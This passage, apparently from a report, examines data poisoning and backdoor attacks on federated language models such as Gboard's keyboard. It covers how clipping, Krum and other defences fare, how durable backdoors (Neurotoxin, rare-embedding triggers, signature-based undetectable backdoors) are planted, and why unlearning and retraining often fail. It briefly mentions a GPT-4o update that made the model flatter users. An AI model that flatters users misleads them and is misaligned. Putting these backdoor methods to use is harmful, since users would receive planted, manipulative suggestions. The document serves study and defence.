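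When phones compute the updates, altered software could ignore a cap on examples per phone, because the server can't see how many examples each phone used. A program in trusted hardware can count the examples itself and drop the excess. A cap does less against a targeted attack, since a few sentences may be enough to teach the model one phrase, and it can't stop an attacker from spreading false sentences over more phones.

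The same researchers noticed that attacks also had less effect when every honest phone held more data. A company could require a minimum number of examples from each phone, but this would exclude people who type little.

Gboard's fixed vocabularies also restrict what an attacker can plant. The next-word model can't suggest a word that isn't on its list, such as a made-up brand name, however often an attacker types it. The attacker also can't easily attach a suggestion to a surname that is missing from the list, because the model can't tell it apart from other unknown words. But "fraud" and many well-known surnames are on the list, and the vocabulary doesn't stop an attacker from training the model to suggest "fraud" after one of those names. The fixed vocabulary also keeps the model from suggesting new slang until Google's separate search for new words, which attackers can also target, finds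 it.

### What Google and Apple use

Xu and colleagues mention that in 2020 Google's researchers published an account of training production language models with clipping and noise. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore gave an incomplete description of Gboard in 2021, when they named it and Apple's Siri as examples of systems that used plain averaging, which they called the only aggregation rule in practical use.

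Google describes several of the protections in this section in its documents. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* states that the server averages the updates, that an attestation token protects against botnets and that engineers must respect minimum group sizes. Google has also deployed two generations of secure aggregation, and says that its use was limited because phones had to stay online. None of these documents describes a median, Krum or a trusted comparison set in Gboard's training.

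Choosing clipping and averaging is understandable because they work with secure aggregation, reduce accuracy only slightly and don't exclude people for writing unusually. With them, an attacker's influence is roughly proportional to the number of phones the attacker controls, as long as those phones can't avoid the clipping.

Google could now add stricter checks for the Gboard models that it trains in trusted hardware. Such checks would be harder to add to its 2026 system for statistics on Android's safety features, because reports stay encrypted even inside the trusted hardware, and each phone would have to prove that its value was possible.

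## How much damage could an attack do at real scale?

Researchers disagree, partly because they have tested different attacks. In simulations of attacks meant to reduce a model's overall accuracy, attackers who controlled 1% of clients could hardly lower it if the server clipped their updates. But backdoors on rare inputs have survived clipping in simulations with about the same share of attackers.

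### The case that production systems are robust

Shejwalkar and colleagues argued that earlier studies had tested untargeted attacks under unrealistic conditions. Those studies typically had 50 to 100 clients, all of which took part in every round, and attackers controlled 20% to 50% of them. In production, the server picks only a small fraction of the clients for each round, and Shejwalkar's team estimated that attackers would control at most 0.1% of all clients in attacks that use false data and 0.01% in attacks that use forged updates.

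They ran simulations closer to those conditions with three public datasets: handwritten characters, small photographs, and shopping records to sort into 100 groups. Training lasted 500 rounds, or 1,000 for the photographs. The paper's introduction gives these accuracies for a server that simply averages the updates:

| Dataset | Clients | Chosen per round | No attack | False data from 0.1% | Forged updates from 0.01% |
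|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Handwriting | 34,000 | 50 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Photographs | 1,000 | 25 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 5,000 | 25 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The paper's results for handwriting are inconsistent. According to the introduction, false data lowered accuracy by 2 percentage points and forged updates lowered it by 10. The section that describes the experiments gives drops of about 5 points for false data and about 2 for forged updates, which reverses which attack did more harm. The paper also gives two different figures for accuracy on the shopping records without an attack, 85.4% in the introduction and 81.2% in an appendix.

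Each simulated attacker who supplied false data had 20,000 or 50,000 false examples, about 1,000 times the number of examples an honest client had in the handwriting and photograph tests. In a later passage, the effect of the same quantity is described as negligible on both datasets, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of 5 points.

The results varied less when the server used a simple defence. With clipping, Multi-Krum or a trimmed mean, no attack within the researchers' limits lowered accuracy by more than about 1 percentage point on any dataset. The losses mostly stayed below 1 point even when attackers controlled 1% of clients, which is 100 times the researchers' limit for attacks that forge updates.

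Clipping did as well as the more complicated rules when attackers controlled these shares of clients. At 10%, it did about as well as the trimmed mean on photographs and better on handwriting, although the trimmed mean should in theory withstand attackers controlling up to 25% of clients.

The researchers also ran a longer test of 5,000 rounds, in which 0.1% of clients forged updates. The attack did not affect the models protected by Multi-Krum or by the trimmed mean, and the model protected by clipping lost less than 5 points. That is a small loss for such a long attack, but the researchers also argue that a competitor could profit from a loss of only a few points.

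Two of the four researchers, Peter Kairouz and Daniel Ramage, worked at Google, which relies on this kind of training. They knew how production systems run, but they also had an interest in finding them safe. Other researchers can repeat the simulations, which used public data, but the limits of 0.1% and 0.01% are harder to check because they come largely from a Google workshop, a description of Google's system and a survey that Kairouz helped to lead.

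### What random selection protects against

Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the small losses under plain averaging to random selection. When attackers control very few clients, many rounds include none of them. If they control a share $\alpha$ of all phones and the server picks $n$ at random, the chance that a round includes at least one malicious phone is

$$1 - (1-\alpha)^n$$

This chance rises quickly with the size of the round:

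| Phones per round | 0.01% malicious | 0.1% malicious |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 500 | 4.9% | 39% |
| 5,000 | 39% | 99.3% |
| 6,500 | 48% | 99.9% |

The simulations had at most 50 clients per round, but production rounds can have up to 5,000, according to the paper, and Gboard's language models have been trained with 6,500. If 0.01% of clients are malicious, at least one malicious client takes part in about one of every 200 rounds when each round has 50 clients, and in about two of every five when each has 5,000.

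Under plain averaging, one forged update is enough to ruin the model. In simulations where attackers multiplied their updates by an enormous number, such as $10^{20}$, the model stopped learning as soon as the server selected one of the malicious clients. When 1% of clients were malicious, selecting more clients per round made the attack more damaging.

Each attack's score is based on the highest accuracy the model reached at any time during training, which hides some of this damage. A model that reached 80% and then collapsed would still score 80%. In 500 rounds of 50 clients, with 0.01% of them malicious, the chance of selecting at least one malicious client is about 92%, so most such runs would end with a ruined model. Engineers could return to an earlier version, but they could not safely continue training until they had blocked the attackers.

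The smallest shares also don't correspond to whole numbers of clients. 0.01% of the clients is 3.4 clients in the handwriting simulation, half a client in the shopping simulation, and a tenth of a client in the photograph simulation. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers simulated a fraction of a client.

With clipping, the size of the round matters much less. Suppose 0.01% of phones are malicious and the server scales any update larger than $C$ down to $C$. In rounds of 50, about one round in 200 includes a malicious phone, which can move that round's average by up to $C/50$. That is $C/10{,}000$ per round when averaged over all 200. Rounds of 5,000 include half a malicious phone on average, and each one can move the round's average by up to $C/5{,}000$. The average effect is again $C/10{,}000$ per round, but it is spread more evenly across rounds.

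The experiments match this calculation. When the server used clipping or another robust rule, the number of clients per round had no noticeable effect on the attacks. The results with clipping should therefore apply to rounds as large as Gboard's, but the results for forged updates under plain averaging do not.

Clipping, then, provides more of the protection against forged updates than random selection does, as long as attackers can't skip it.

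False text is less dangerous under plain averaging because the genuine training software limits the size of the update. If 5 phones in a round of 5,000 send false text, their effect on the model's general accuracy should be small even without clipping.

### The dispute over backdoors

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks, on the grounds that these affect every user, can go unnoticed for a long time and are harder to carry out than backdoors. Because backdoors are easier, the study's results can't show that production systems resist backdoors. In an appendix, the researchers acknowledge that attackers can plant a backdoor with simple mislabelled data despite the best defences of the time.

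Sun, Kairouz and two colleagues studied backdoors in 2019. All four worked at Google, one as an intern. In their test, clipping, with a little noise if necessary, largely kept a model from learning to read certain people's handwritten sevens as ones.

Earlier researchers had assumed that only the attacker held examples of the targeted inputs. Sun and colleagues thought this unrealistic, so they let honest clients hold some of the targeted people's sevens, correctly labelled. Each time one of these clients took part, its update helped to repair the model.

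The backdoor also worked much better when 3.3% of the 3,383 simulated users were malicious than when 0.33% were, and the researchers concluded that attacks became less effective below about 1%. They found that a backdoor covering more people's handwriting was harder to plant, because the model had to learn more and because honest users held more examples that contradicted it.

They warned that stronger attacks than theirs might be possible. For example, an attacker who took part in many rounds might find a better way to use updates within the size limit.

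A year later, *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) described backdoors that got past the same defences. The attacks used inputs so rare that honest users were unlikely to hold any. In one test, the model learned to label pictures of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. In others, it learned to misread sevens from old Swedish church records, to classify praise for the Greek film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative, and to complete sentences about Athens with unflattering words.

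They tried three versions of the attack:

1. The attacker supplies false data and leaves the training software alone. The data mixes rare inputs with ordinary ones. Too few rare inputs made the backdoor weak, but so did using nothing else.
2. The attacker also alters the software. Whenever training moves the phone's copy of the model too far from the global model, the software pulls it back to within a fixed distance. The final update is then small enough to pass the server's limit.
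3. The attacker trains in the same way, then enlarges the update as far as the limit allows.

Wang and colleagues tested these attacks against five defences: clipping, mild noise, Krum, Multi-Krum and a rule based on a form of the median. One attacker took part in every tenth round. With careful tuning, attackers who altered the software got past all five. In the picture test, attackers who only supplied false data got past clipping and the median rule but struggled against Krum and Multi-Krum.

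The researchers also proved a result that helps to explain why clipping fails here. For a simple type of neural network, and under certain conditions, an attacker can plant a backdoor by changing one layer of the model from $W$ to $W'$, with

$$\lVert W' - W \rVert \le \varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{k}}{\rho}$$

Here $k$ is the number of inputs the attacker targets, and $\varepsilon$ measures how much someone would have to alter those inputs to get the attacker's answer from the existing model. The number $\rho$ is close to zero if the model can barely tell some of the inputs apart. The attacker therefore needs only a small change to the model when targeting a few inputs that look clearly different from everything else. Clipping lets small changes through, and attackers can spread a larger change over many rounds.

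Stricter rules stopped some of the attacks but also excluded honest users. In one test, ten honest clients held pictures of Southwest planes with the correct label. Krum, one of these rules, never selected an update from any of them or from the attacker.

These findings are compatible with those of Sun and colleagues. When Wang and colleagues gave honest clients some of the rare examples with correct labels, the attack also became weaker. It was still fairly strong when honest clients held half of the examples, and weaker when they held 90%. So clipping is a good defence against a backdoor on something that many users type, because their own typing counteracts it, but a poor one when almost nobody types the phrase.

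Shejwalkar himself later found the same weakness. In *Quantifying and Enhancing the Security of Federated Learning* (2023), he reports that backdoors on rare inputs were "very effective" against averaging with clipping when an attacker took part in every tenth round. Personalising the model on each phone greatly reduced their effect. He tested only on pictures, so it is unclear how well personalisation would protect a keyboard. It might help less on a phone whose owner has never typed the targeted phrase.

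### Backdoors in text models

Wang and colleagues tested backdoor defences on pictures and on the classification of tweets as positive or negative, but not on next-word prediction. Other research suggests that text models have a specific vulnerability in how they represent rare words. A language model stores a separate list of numbers, called an embedding, for each word in its vocabulary, and honest training seldom changes the embeddings of words that people rarely type.

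*Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) describes an attack that plants a backdoor only in the embeddings of rare words. The researchers set the clipping limit as low as they could without harming the model's ordinary performance. Clipping disrupted the backdoor slightly during training, but by the end the backdoor worked almost as well as without clipping. A lower limit weakened both the backdoor and the model. Adding noise helped even less, since the backdoor still worked about 75% of the time with enough noise to noticeably harm the model.

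The tests on Reddit comments in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* had similar results. With clipping and mild noise, two of the three backdoors still worked 57% and 55% of the time. When each client added enough noise to meet a formal privacy limit of $\varepsilon = 1.7$, the three worked 45%, 43% and 55% of the time.

Gboard has further defences, and its fixed vocabulary leaves an attacker fewer rare words to choose from. However, many ordinary phrases made of common words are rare, and an attacker can use one of those instead.

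### Tests at realistic shares

Wang and colleagues report that their backdoors work if at least 0.5% to 1% of users are malicious. Even the lower figure is five times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered realistic for false data, and 50 times their limit for forged updates. Of a billion installations, 0.5% would be five million phones, so an attack on everyone who uses Gboard is implausible. An attack on the keyboard model for one small language would be affordable, because if a million phones contributed to it, the attacker would need 5,000, which would cost $125,000 at $25 each.

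The share of clients an attacker must control depends heavily on the defence. Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed 0.01% of all clients when the server did not clip updates, but 5% of the clients in a round when it clipped them and added noise.

Recent experiments seldom show what happens when 0.1% or 0.01% of clients are malicious, because many simulate only about 100 clients, so a single attacker is already 1%. *DOPA* (2025) presents a backdoor attack that uses a single malicious client, but that is a realistic share only if the simulated population is large enough. Dao and colleagues simulated more than 80,000 clients in one test, but made 10% of them malicious.

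In several of the 19 studies that Lian and colleagues reviewed, attackers controlled 10% or 20% of clients. Most of the studies reported how many clients were malicious but not how many of those the server selected in each round. A malicious client affects the model only when the server selects it, so the results are hard to apply to a larger system.

An attacker with a smaller share might only need more time. Wang and colleagues found that when attackers took part less often, the backdoor developed more slowly but still appeared with enough training. They tested shares down to 0.5%. At 0.01%, honest users' updates and noise might erase the backdoor faster than the attackers could rebuild it. A backdoor triggered by a phrase that almost nobody types would have the best chance of surviving, because honest users' updates would do the least to erase it.

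### What a small targeted change could do

An untargeted attack that lowered a keyboard's accuracy by 1 percentage point would cause one more wrong suggestion per 100 words. Someone who types 300 words a day would see three more a day, so the attack would be a minor nuisance to every user.

A targeted attack can reach many people while changing only a tiny share of a model's predictions. Suppose 50 million people use a keyboard model and type 300 words a day each. If one person in 1,000 types a certain politician's surname once a day, a backdoor that suggests "fraud" after it would reach 50,000 people daily. Only about one word in 300,000 would be affected, so the model's overall accuracy would fall by at most about 0.0003 percentage points, which is too little for any test of general accuracy to detect.

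The experiments measure how often a model makes the planted suggestion, not how often people accept it or whether it changes their opinions. Many people would ignore the suggestion "fraud" or find it odd. A commercial suggestion might work better because people would have less reason to notice it. Sun and colleagues give the example of a keyboard that suggests a particular restaurant after "my favorite restaurant is", but the restaurant's owner would gain only from people who typed the phrase and lived nearby.

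A keyboard attack is also harder the more people it would reach, because honest typing would counteract a malicious suggestion attached to a common phrase. Few people would see one attached to a rare phrase. Wang and colleagues expect backdoors on rare inputs to affect small groups more than the general public. For example, a backdoor could attach insults to the name of a minority's festival, which most users would never see but members of that minority might see often.

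Traffic on a map is easiest to fake on quiet roads, where there are few drivers to mislead. A false jam on such a road would usually delay a few people by several minutes. The harm could be much greater if the attacker wanted to divert one particular person, or if a false Wi-Fi location sent an ambulance to the wrong street.

This conflict doesn't arise with a spam filter, because the attacker writes the messages. The trigger can be a phrase that no honest person uses, which makes the backdoor easier to plant, and the attacker can then send it to millions of people. If a filter normally stops 99.9% of a fraudster's emails, 10,000 out of 10 million would get through. A backdoor that worked only half the time would let through about five million.

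A service like Gmail has other defences that might stop the messages, and recipients would soon report them as spam. The filter could learn from those reports, but some recipients might already have entered their passwords on the fraudster's site.

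## Can a model that learned from corrupted data be trusted again?

A company can trust its model again if it returns to a version from before the attack or trains a new one without the attacker's data. To do either with confidence, it has to know when the attack began or which data was false. A company that avoids seeing its users' data may know neither. Repairs to an existing model that take less computation than retraining often leave some of the damage behind.

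### Why suspicion remains

Suppose Google discovers that someone has been typing false sentences into Gboard on thousands of phones, and blocks those phones. The model may have already learned something from the false sentences, but the engineers don't know which phrase to test.

Testing the model on ordinary sentences is unlikely to reveal a planted suggestion that remains. If the suggestion affects one word in 300,000, a test of 100,000 words has only about a 28% chance of including it. Even if it appeared, it would be one of more than 80,000 wrong suggestions in a model only as accurate as an early Gboard model, whose first suggestion was right 16.4% of the time.

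The engineers could search systematically instead. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 100 million two-word phrases and a trillion three-word ones. Gboard's models are small enough for a computer to try many of these, but someone would still have to decide which of the model's suggestions were malicious. Comparing the model with an earlier version would narrow the search, though the way people write also changes between versions.

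An untargeted attack leaves a similar doubt, because the engineers have no clean model whose accuracy they could compare.

In federated learning, the company also has no stored sentences to search, and it may be unable to examine individual updates.

### Errors that users repeat

A keyboard's suggestions influence what people type, and the next model may learn from that typing. Suppose 1% of people who type a politician's surname would follow it with "fraud" of their own accord. A poisoned model now suggests the word, and 5% of the others accept it. If $b$ is the natural share and $a$ is the share of the others who accept, the share in the new training data is

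$$s = b + a(1-b)$$

which is 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99, or about 6%.

Suppose the keyboard shows three suggestions and a word needs a 3% share to be one of them. At 6%, "fraud" stays on the screen, people keep accepting it, and the next model learns it again. Without the attack, its share would have stayed at 1% and the keyboard would never have suggested it. If only 1% of people accepted the suggestion, the word's share would be about 2% and it would disappear at the next training run.

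These figures are invented, and the real effect depends on how often people accept a suggestion they hadn't intended to type. But if the error sustains itself, blocking the attacker's phones won't stop it, because the new examples come from honest people on genuine phones. Even a model trained from scratch on their recent typing would learn the planted word.

### How long planted behaviour lasts

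Without that kind of feedback, backdoors in federated models usually fade after the attackers leave. Honest phones keep sending updates, and some of these change the parameters that the backdoor depends on. Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, made backdoors last longer by putting them in parameters that honest phones rarely change. The attacker's phone does this in three steps:

1. It uses the previous round's combined update to estimate what honest phones will send next.
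2. It finds the small percentage of parameters that changed most.
3. It trains on the backdoor but leaves those parameters alone.

The method works because most of the change in a typical round is concentrated in a small number of parameters.

The researchers tested Neurotoxin on a next-word model trained on Reddit posts, with 8,000 simulated devices, ten of which took part in each round. The server clipped updates as tightly as it could without harming training. The attacker controlled one device in each of the rounds it attacked, and wanted the model to complete phrases such as "people in Athens are" with an insult. After the attacker left, an ordinary backdoor fell below 50% accuracy within 11 rounds and stopped working after 24. The Neurotoxin backdoor stayed above 50% for 67 rounds and still worked occasionally after 170.

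Google trained one English Gboard model for 5,000 rounds, so 67 rounds would be little more than 1% of its training. A backdoor planted halfway through would probably be gone by the end. One planted in the last few rounds would be released with the finished model, and data from honest users could not weaken it until Google released a new version. An attacker who can keep poisoning the model until training ends therefore doesn't need a durable backdoor.

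Newer attacks last much longer. *SPA* (2025) describes a backdoor that still worked more than 90% of the time over 900 rounds after the attack, although the server used no defence. The attack made the model represent inputs containing the trigger much like genuine examples of the target class, so honest updates did less to undo the backdoor.

*Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) reports a test of a new backdoor against a defence called FLAME, which filters and clips updates and adds noise. The malicious clients took part for 400 rounds and then left. The new backdoor remained highly accurate, while Neurotoxin's gradually declined. This test used small photographs, so it doesn't show how long a planted phrase would survive in a keyboard model.

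A backdoor's strength during the attack is also a poor predictor of how long it will last, according to *STAIN-FL* (2026), which tested attacks on federated surveillance systems. Some backdoors weakened at first and then settled at a level where they still worked. So a company that sees a backdoor weakening can't assume that further honest training will remove it.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

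Some backdoors are provably undetectable, but the proof assumes an attacker with more power than a phone's owner has. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. That company secretly sells applicants small changes to their details that guarantee approval.

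One version of the backdoor uses a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. The trainer hides a check in the model. It treats one part of an application as a message and another part as its signature, and if the two match, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. A bank that can only submit applications and look at the answers would have to forge a signature to find even one application that triggers the backdoor. Seeing some of the altered applications would not help it create others.

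A bank that could inspect the parameters might find that check. For this case, the researchers designed a second backdoor for a method called random Fourier features, which begins by drawing random numbers. The trainer uses the correct data and program but replaces the random numbers with ones that contain a hidden pattern. No efficient program can distinguish the resulting model from one without a backdoor, even when given all the parameters and training data.

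The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. Most cryptographers believe this, but nobody has proved it. The result for a bank that can see the parameters covers only random Fourier features and a simple kind of neural network, not language models in general.

The attacker also has to control the training. A dishonest engineer or a supplier of ready-made models might have that control, but someone who types false sentences into a phone doesn't. Goldwasser and colleagues thought poisoned data would probably leave traces that a defender with access to the parameters could find.

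*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a proof that supports part of this view. If an attacker can influence a model only through the answers attached to its training examples, the model has to learn from those examples which inputs contain the trigger. A defender who has as many examples, correctly marked as containing the trigger or not, can learn the same rule by running the same training.

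Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found no backdoor that was both effective and impossible for the defender to reconstruct. But a company that only suspects an attack has no marked examples of the trigger, and access to the parameters doesn't automatically provide them. The proof also doesn't cover forged updates, which alter the parameters directly.

A company may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see any. Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To add $x$ and $y$ safely, pick a random number $u$ and use

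$$x + y = (x + u) + (y - u)$$

The program now does three calculations on numbers that an attacker could not have predicted. All three are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³), so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer almost always gives the right sum. This works even if the attacker had corrupted the answer for the original $x$ and $y$.

This works because addition follows a known rule that connects the answer for one input with the answers for others. Goldwasser and colleagues proved similar results for models whose correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, or depend on only a few features. Nobody knows a comparable rule for language, where the words that follow a thousand random phrases don't determine which word should follow a particular surname.

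### Returning to an earlier version or starting again

If the company can't find or cancel out a backdoor, it has to replace or repair the model. Each method depends on what the company has kept:

| Remedy | What the company must have kept | What it must know |
|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier version | old versions of the model | when the attack began |
| Retrain from the start | the training data, or access to phones that hold it | which data or phones to exclude |
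| Recover from stored updates | every global model and each phone's updates | which phones were malicious |
| Train further on clean data | examples it can trust | nothing about the attack |
| Unlearn the false examples | the false examples and usually the genuine ones | which examples are false |

The quickest fix is to return to an earlier version of the model. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o in about a day, but it knew which update had made the model flatter users. A company that discovers a backdoor may not know when the attack started, so it may not know which version is safe to restore. Restoring an earlier version also erases whatever the model has learned since, such as new words.

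Keeping old models conflicts less with users' privacy than keeping old data, especially if the company trained the models with differential privacy. For Gboard, Google could also go back to a model trained only on public and synthetic text. No keyboard user could have poisoned that model directly, though it would predict real typing less accurately.

Retraining removes the attack completely if the company excludes all the false data. In the older form of federated learning, the phones would have to repeat the training work. Training the Brazilian Portuguese model took more than 24 million contributions, and some phones would since have deleted the sentences they used. The attacker's phones could also take part again, because the server can't identify them.

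Releasing a second model also reveals more about the people whose data trained the first. If each model has a differential privacy guarantee of $\varepsilon = 1$, the simplest calculation adds these values, giving $\varepsilon = 2$ for someone whose data went into both.

A company that removes only some of the false data may gain nothing. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that any poison left in the data can plant the trigger again when the company retrains. When Souly and colleagues trained language models from scratch, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a trigger at every model size they tested. If an attacker planted 1,250 and the company found 80% of them, 250 would remain.

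Google's encrypted-upload system could make retraining easier. While the decryption keys are valid, an approved program could in principle search the uploads for suspicious sentences, discard them and retrain the model without showing anyone the text. After the keys expire, nobody can read the uploads, which protects users but also ends the chance to investigate.

### Recovery from stored updates

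A server that has kept every phone's updates can avoid repeating most of the work. Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *FedRecover*, start training again without the malicious phones and estimate what each remaining phone would have sent:

$$\hat{\Delta}_{i,t} = \Delta_{i,t} + H_{i,t}\,(\hat{\theta}_t - \theta_t)$$

Here $\Delta_{i,t}$ is the update that phone $i$ sent in round $t$ of the original training, $\theta_t$ is the poisoned model the phone started from in that round, and $\hat{\theta}_t$ is the recovered model. The matrix $H_{i,t}$ estimates how the phone's update changes when the model changes.

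For example, a parameter might be 1.0 in the poisoned model when the phone sends an update of +0.05, and 1.1 in the recovered model. If $H$ is −0.2, the estimated update is 0.05 − 0.2 × (1.1 − 1.0) = 0.03.

Errors in these estimates could build up, so the server still requests real updates from the phones in the first few rounds, at regular intervals after that, and in the last few rounds. It also requests them when an estimate looks unusually large.

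In one test on handwritten digits, 40 of 100 clients were malicious and their backdoor worked every time. After recovery with FedRecover, the backdoor worked 1% of the time, and the model misread 7% of ordinary digits. Complete retraining gave the same results, but FedRecover required 88% less work from the clients on average. It also recovered the model when the server had misidentified some malicious clients.

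For Gboard, storage would not be the main problem. With 6,500 phones per round and 2.4 million parameters at four bytes each, the updates from one round would take up about 62 gigabytes. Two thousand rounds would need about 125 terabytes, which a large company could manage.

But storing the updates would break Google's promise not to log them, and with secure aggregation the server would have none to store.

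The method would also work poorly for phones that seldom take part, because the server estimates $H$ by comparing several of a phone's earlier updates. Cao and colleagues describe the method assuming, for simplicity, that every client joins every round. But a Brazilian phone could contribute to Gboard's model at most twice.

### Further training on clean data

The company can instead keep the poisoned model and train it further on data it trusts. It can do this without knowing anything about the attack or the attacker. Further training also works against many ordinary backdoors, such as the older attack in the Neurotoxin test, which weakened quickly.

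Further training on clean sentences is least reliable against a backdoor triggered by a rare phrase, because those sentences may never contain the phrase. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a trainer can make a backdoor based on digital signatures survive such training.

### Unlearning

Unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular examples from a model with much less computation than retraining. Researchers developed it largely for privacy, because laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) let people ask companies to delete their data. It might also remove the effects of poisoning if the company can identify the false examples.

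*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods under better conditions than a company would normally have. Each method received a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the original training's computing time. The researchers tested the methods on a model that recognises small photographs and on GPT-2, a language model with 355 million parameters, which judged whether film reviews were positive. They poisoned between 1.5% and 2.5% of the training data.

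None of the methods removed every kind of poison. The results below are for an untargeted attack with 1,250 poisoned pictures out of 50,000:

| Treatment | Accuracy on test pictures |
|---|---:|
| None | 69.6% |
| Further training on the clean pictures | 86.7% |
| SCRUB, which trains the model to differ from the poisoned one only on the false examples | 84.2% |
| Further training of the last three layers | 63.8% |
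| Retraining the last three layers from scratch | 43.3% |
| Reversing the training on the false examples | 10.0% |
| Retraining without the false examples | 89.2% |

Further training repaired most of the damage here, but it usually failed against targeted attacks. The model's general accuracy stayed high even then, so an engineer who checked only that could wrongly believe the repair had worked. Two of the other methods made the damage from the untargeted attack worse, and reversing the training left the model no better than guessing among the ten kinds of object.

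In the language test, the attack used the word "Disney" as a trigger, and no method removed the backdoor. How the model produced its answers also mattered. Some methods reduced the effect of a different kind of poison when GPT-2 chose between two labels, but they failed against the backdoor when the model wrote its answer as text.

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for these failures. In experiments on simpler models, removing poisoned examples required a much larger change to the parameters than removing the same number of ordinary ones. The change also had to go in a direction in which training on clean examples hardly moves the parameters. Neurotoxin exploits a similar weakness by hiding a backdoor in parameters that uncompromised phones rarely change.

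Other results are less discouraging. Earlier researchers had found that simpler backdoors could be removed by one of the eight methods, selective synaptic dampening, which shrinks the parameters that matter much more for the false examples than for the rest. Pawelczyk and colleagues think it failed in their tests because their attacks were stronger. *MUBox* (2025) likewise reports that success varies greatly with the type of attack, even when the company has identified the poisoned data. Schoepf and Foster improved selective synaptic dampening for cases where the company has found only some of the poison, and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

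### Checking that a repair worked

A common test for unlearning checks whether the model still responds to the deleted examples as if it had been trained on them. Pawelczyk and colleagues found this test misleading. They added invisible random noise to some training examples as a tracer, ran several unlearning methods and looked for signs of the noise in the model. The common test suggested that most methods had worked, but the tracer showed that none had fully removed the examples.

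In June 2026, Google published another kind of check in *New framework for auditing machine unlearning* (Ribero, 2026). Ribero explains that auditors often compare the repaired model with one retrained without the deleted data and treat any difference as a failure. But two models trained on identical data can also differ, for instance because the examples were in different batches, so this comparison rejects even safe models.

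The new test measures whether the repaired model's outputs are closer to those of the retrained model or to those of the original, compromised one. Of the methods Google tried, only retraining the model with random labels on the data it should forget passed. Fine-tuning, pruning and selective synaptic dampening failed. Google used simplified versions of the methods, so the results don't establish which would work best in practice. Nachez points out in *Machine unlearning* that Google has also not yet validated the test on large language models.

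The test needs a retrained model for comparison, and a company that has one could use it instead of the repaired model. The test is therefore more useful for choosing a repair method on small models than for checking each repair of a large one. A repaired model could also pass the test and still contain a backdoor, because the auditor may not compare any outputs that the trigger would change.

*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) also found that several common unlearning methods performed poorly on photographs and on text by Shakespeare. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) reports that a model can remain distinguishable from a retrained one even after unlearning ordinary, clean examples rather than malicious ones.

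### The conflict with deleting data

A company can generally make a model unlearn a false example only if it has kept the example and enough information to recognise it as false. If someone steals these records or an employee misuses them, honest users are exposed too. A company that deletes typed text promptly protects those users but can't investigate an attack it discovers a year later.

A deletion request could even help an attacker. After the company has trained on false conversations, the attacker could ask it to delete them. If the company removed them from its records but left the model unchanged, it would lose evidence of the attack without removing the backdoor.

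The company could keep records for a limited time, or keep them encrypted so that only approved programs can search them. Both options let it investigate recent attacks without giving staff free access to the data, but they don't help with an attack it discovers after the records expire.

### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that manipulate training data. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and safety functions in some regulated products, such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems the Act lists by use, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products.

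Word suggestions and spam filtering are not on the Act's list, so this duty would not normally cover Gboard or Gmail's filter. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also provide adequate cybersecurity, but the article that requires this does not mention data poisoning by name.
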